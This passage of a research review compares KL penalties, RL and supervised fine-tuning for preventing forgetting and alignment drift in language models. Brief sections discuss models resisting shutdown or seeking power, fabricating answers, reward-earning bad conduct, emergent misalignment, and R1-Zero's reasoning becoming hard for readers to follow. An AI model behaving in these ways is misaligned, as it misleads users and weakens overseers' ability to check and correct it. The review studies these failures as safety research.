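*RL's Razor* compares GRPO without a KL penalty (β = 0) to supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, tried dozens of settings, and tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. Under GRPO, the benchmark scores stayed nearly the same as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with a substantial drop in those scores.

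The models' internal activations showed the same contrast. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the training tasks, a measure of similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means no change.

To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Across many runs, the forward KL on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, and the reverse KL explained 93%. No measure of change in the weights explained more than 58%. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

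The choice of algorithm affected forgetting only through the policy it produced. When the researchers chose digit labels that kept the classifier as close as possible to its starting point, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a classifier trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning had.

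This seems to favour a KL penalty, which lowers the divergence at a given reward, but reinforcement learning may already keep the divergence low without one. In the three-answer example, the penalty reduced the divergence at 99% accuracy by less than a tenth, from 2.40 to 2.22 nats. Supervised training on answer B alone would raise the divergence to 3.91 nats.

Chen, Razin and colleagues tested the penalty's contribution directly in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks, which were following instructions, answering general knowledge questions and playing the arithmetic game Countdown. They measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives results for the two larger models in percentage points. The supervised models learned from a 70-billion-parameter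 model's correct answers, and GRPO used a β of 0.05.

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
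| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, gains and losses stayed about the same, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. They conclude that GRPO causes little forgetting because it trains on the current policy's own responses, and that the penalty is not a major cause of this effect.

By the equal-reward test, the penalty preserved nothing extra in most of these runs, but GRPO's losses were already close to zero, so there was almost nothing to preserve. The exception was the task on which the Llama model forgot most. The runs were short, at two passes through 10,000 to 13,000 examples, so they provide little evidence about long training.

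The evidence that current samples matter is stronger. Supervised training on the initial model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass, it matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary supervised training, with little or no forgetting.

They explain the difference with a simulation in which the policy is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on outside data stretches the new curve towards the target and takes probability from the old one. Training on the policy's own samples moves the new curve and leaves the old one mostly unchanged. If the policy has only one curve, it forgets slightly more when trained on its own samples than on outside data. Even with two curves, it begins to forget when trained on its own samples if the target is far from anything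 it already does.

They also doubt that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting as well as *RL's Razor* suggests. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. One small Qwen model lost 14 points after supervised training with a forward KL of 3.0, while a small Llama model lost nothing after GRPO with a forward KL of 70.6.

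Part of this disagreement may come from pooling different tasks. The 3.0 is from general knowledge questions and the 70.6 is from Countdown, where every method produced far larger divergences. Within each task, GRPO had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. But of the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the higher divergence did not always cause more forgetting. Divergence on the training prompts seems to be a useful warning sign, but it is not enough to determine how much a model has forgotten.

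It is also unclear how much ability these models really lost. The Llama model's win rate on open-ended chat was 41.6% before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown, and 0.0% after supervised training on the same game. A score of zero suggests the model had started to answer everything as if it were an arithmetic puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that a little retraining, or a well-chosen prompt, can bring back abilities that seem lost.

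The best evidence from longer training in favour of the penalty is still the *APO* run, in which the model trained without it eventually fell behind. However, that evidence comes from one project and a model that handles images. Hu and colleagues' largest model kept its general knowledge without any penalty.

### Penalties on the old task's prompts

If protection is strongest where the developer measures divergence, the developer could measure it on the tasks the model should remember. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, tests this with several penalties, including CoKL, which it introduces. CoKL keeps only one of the three parts of the forward KL described earlier, the divergence among correct answers.

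The three-answer example shows why this might help. When unpenalised training reaches 99% accuracy, the forward KL is 3.86 nats. Of this, 3.82 comes from the higher rate of correct answers and only 0.04 from the changed balance between A and B, so almost all of the penalty opposes the improvement the reward is meant to produce.

The researchers first tested the method in a simulation with 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct for any given input. To compare the penalties at equal reward, they set the strength of each so that the resulting policy was about 96% correct. CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use than the other penalties.

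They then trained Qwen3 models in two stages, first on mathematics for 200 steps and then on general chat for 600 to 800 steps, with a reward model scoring the chat responses. The reference was the model at the end of the mathematics stage. During the chat stage, they computed the KL penalty only on mathematics prompts drawn from a stored set of 512. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, in percent, and average chat reward, which has its own scale.

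| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before chat training) | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
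| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

The second row of results is evidence against the idea that learning from current samples is enough to prevent forgetting. These models also learned from their own responses, yet without a penalty the smallest lost nine tenths of its mathematical ability. One possible reason is that the chat reward tended to favour shorter responses, which may have taught the models to reason less. Training with a chat reward model may also move a policy much further from its original behaviour than training on a new kind of puzzle does. Larger models forgot less, but even the four-billion-parameter one lost a fifth of its score.

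CoKL passes the equal-reward test. At every model size, models trained with it matched or exceeded the unpenalised model's chat reward and kept far more mathematical ability. The full forward KL also passes at four billion parameters. The penalties cannot have preserved this ability merely by slowing learning, because these models learned the new task just as well.

The models kept their mathematical ability mostly through rehearsal. The forward penalties train the policy on answers that the reference wrote earlier, so the policy kept training on mathematics while it learned to chat. When the researchers removed this part of CoKL from the 1.7-billion-parameter model's training, almost all of the benefit disappeared. None of the runs used the usual penalty on the chat prompts themselves, so they don't show how much mathematical ability it would have preserved.

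CoKL's own contribution was smaller. Compared with plain rehearsal of correct answers, it raised the chat reward by 5.1 points for the smallest model, 1.4 for the middle one and 0.2 for the largest, with almost no difference in mathematics. Dropping the wrong answers from the forward KL also made little difference. The argument for CoKL assumes that a penalty on the rate of correct answers holds back learning, but here the reference had already learned mathematics, and the researchers wanted to pull the policy back towards the reference's accuracy.

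The reverse KL helped the two smaller models, but the largest kept much less mathematics and learned less about chat with it than without any penalty. The researchers had chosen its β of 0.001 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and used the same value at the other sizes. A correctly computed penalty of that strength should not do so much harm, so the run may have become unstable. Whatever the cause, the forward penalties were more reliable here.

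Rehearsal also takes time. For the smallest model, the first training step took 323 seconds with CoKL and 205 seconds without a penalty, partly because mathematics responses are longer than chat responses.

### Refusals and other conduct

Later training can also damage an aligned model's refusals, honesty and willingness to accept correction. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured 15 such behaviours before and after training on mathematics or programming. They used four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with k3 in the loss and a β of 0.005.

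Averaging over the two tasks gave 60 results, one for each pair of model and behaviour. The average absolute change was 1.53 percentage points under reinforcement learning and 4.96 under supervised fine-tuning. With a margin of five points, 47 of the 60 results were statistically equivalent to the original model after reinforcement learning, and 32 were after supervised fine-tuning. All three clear shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in the largest model, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up more answers.

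Elcock and colleagues present this as a broader version of a finding by Cho and colleagues (2025), who reported that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a programmatic checker preserved models' refusals. But Elcock and colleagues did not train without a penalty, so they can't say how much of the stability came from it. The experiments at β = 0 suggest that reinforcement learning would have changed the models little even without the penalty. The supervised runs also used learning rates two to four times as high and took about twice as many steps, which probably explains part of their greater drift.

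Some of the measurements are only loosely related to how a model behaves. To test whether a model seeks power or resists being shut down, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to two written answers. A model can choose the reassuring answer and still behave badly when carrying out a task, and training can make it favour one answer letter over another without changing its underlying tendencies.

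The same researchers also added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. They measured the penalty only on the mathematics and programming examples, so these runs test whether protection spreads to other prompts. The table covers two 3-billion-parameter models and 112 more detailed results.

| β | Average change, points | Shifted | Equivalent to the original | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
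| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

With the largest β, a KL penalty on mathematics and code halved the average change in other behaviours, such as refusal and truthfulness. The two-parameter example shows that such a penalty need not protect other behaviours, but in these models the same updates evidently affected both them and the output on mathematics and code.

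The sweep compares models at equal β rather than at equal skill on the new task. A model that learned half as much mathematics might also have changed half as much in other ways, so the result is as consistent with the penalty slowing all learning as with it specifically preserving the original behaviours. The penalty also pulled the models back towards their original behaviour whether the change had been good or bad. Supervised fine-tuning had improved about as many of the measured behaviours as it had worsened, so a stronger penalty undid improvements too. An effective penalty will also preserve any faults in the original model, such as a tendency to flatter users.

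In another supervised experiment, reported in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its earlier answer. The correct predictions described the original model, so they would become outdated if training changed the model's ordinary behaviour. In one version, the researchers therefore penalised divergence from the original model on general chat data, which made up 1% of the training samples.

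The divergence on held-out transcripts was 0.03, which they compare to the effect of storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The model also kept its ability to reason before answering, which ordinary training on short answers damages. The penalty did not make its predictions more accurate. There is no divergence figure for the unpenalised model, so the size of the penalty's effect is uncertain. If 0.03 is an average per token, as the comparison with 4-bit storage suggests, it adds up to about 30 nats over 1,000 tokens. That is small enough to keep ordinary conversation much the same, but some rare behaviour could still have changed a lot.

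This design suits conduct better than CoKL because it needs no checker. The developer only has to collect prompts on which the model should stay the same. Jung and colleagues show that if the divergence on such prompts averages 0.02 nats per response, the average probability of any chosen kind of bad response can rise by at most 10 percentage points. For refusals, the prompts would need to include harmful requests, which general chat data may seldom contain. Thinking Machines Lab used the same principle when it restored a model's instruction following by distilling the original model on chat prompts.

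All these studies concern accidental damage. Solving mathematics problems doesn't require a model to comply with harmful requests, so the reward doesn't encourage compliance. Bad conduct is much harder to prevent with the penalty when it earns reward. At the β of 0.005 that Elcock and colleagues used, raising a behaviour's probability from 0.001 to 1 incurs a penalty of only 0.035, so any behaviour that adds more than that to the average reward increases the objective.

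None of these experiments tests emergent misalignment either, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The reward or training data favours the fault on coding prompts, so a penalty on those prompts would probably prevent the wider misbehaviour only if it were strong enough to stop the model learning the fault. A penalty on unrelated prompts could in principle let the model learn the fault and still stop it from spreading. Testing this under reinforcement learning would require runs with each kind of penalty and with none, compared at points where the models show the narrow fault to the same degree.

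### Readable reasoning

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows that a small KL penalty can fail to keep a model's reasoning readable. DeepSeek trained it with a β of 0.001 and a reward that did not favour clear writing. The model became much better at mathematics, but DeepSeek reported that its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages within a single response.

This is unsurprising because the penalty for switching languages is small. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the reference switches from English to Chinese one time in a thousand, and tends to continue in Chinese once it has switched. Always switching there lowers the objective by only 0.007, so it is a net gain if it raises the chance of a correct answer by even one percentage point. DeepSeek's reference resets weakened the protection against switching further. Once the reference itself mixes languages, the penalty discourages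 the policy from stopping.

DeepSeek has not reported the same training run without a penalty or with a fixed reference, so the penalty may have slowed the change. The base model was also a weak standard of readability. It was trained on text in both languages and had never been trained to present its reasoning to a reader, so a policy could stay fairly close to it and still produce output that was hard to follow.

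To address the problem in R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. It then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance, so some of the language mixing had probably been helping it find correct answers.
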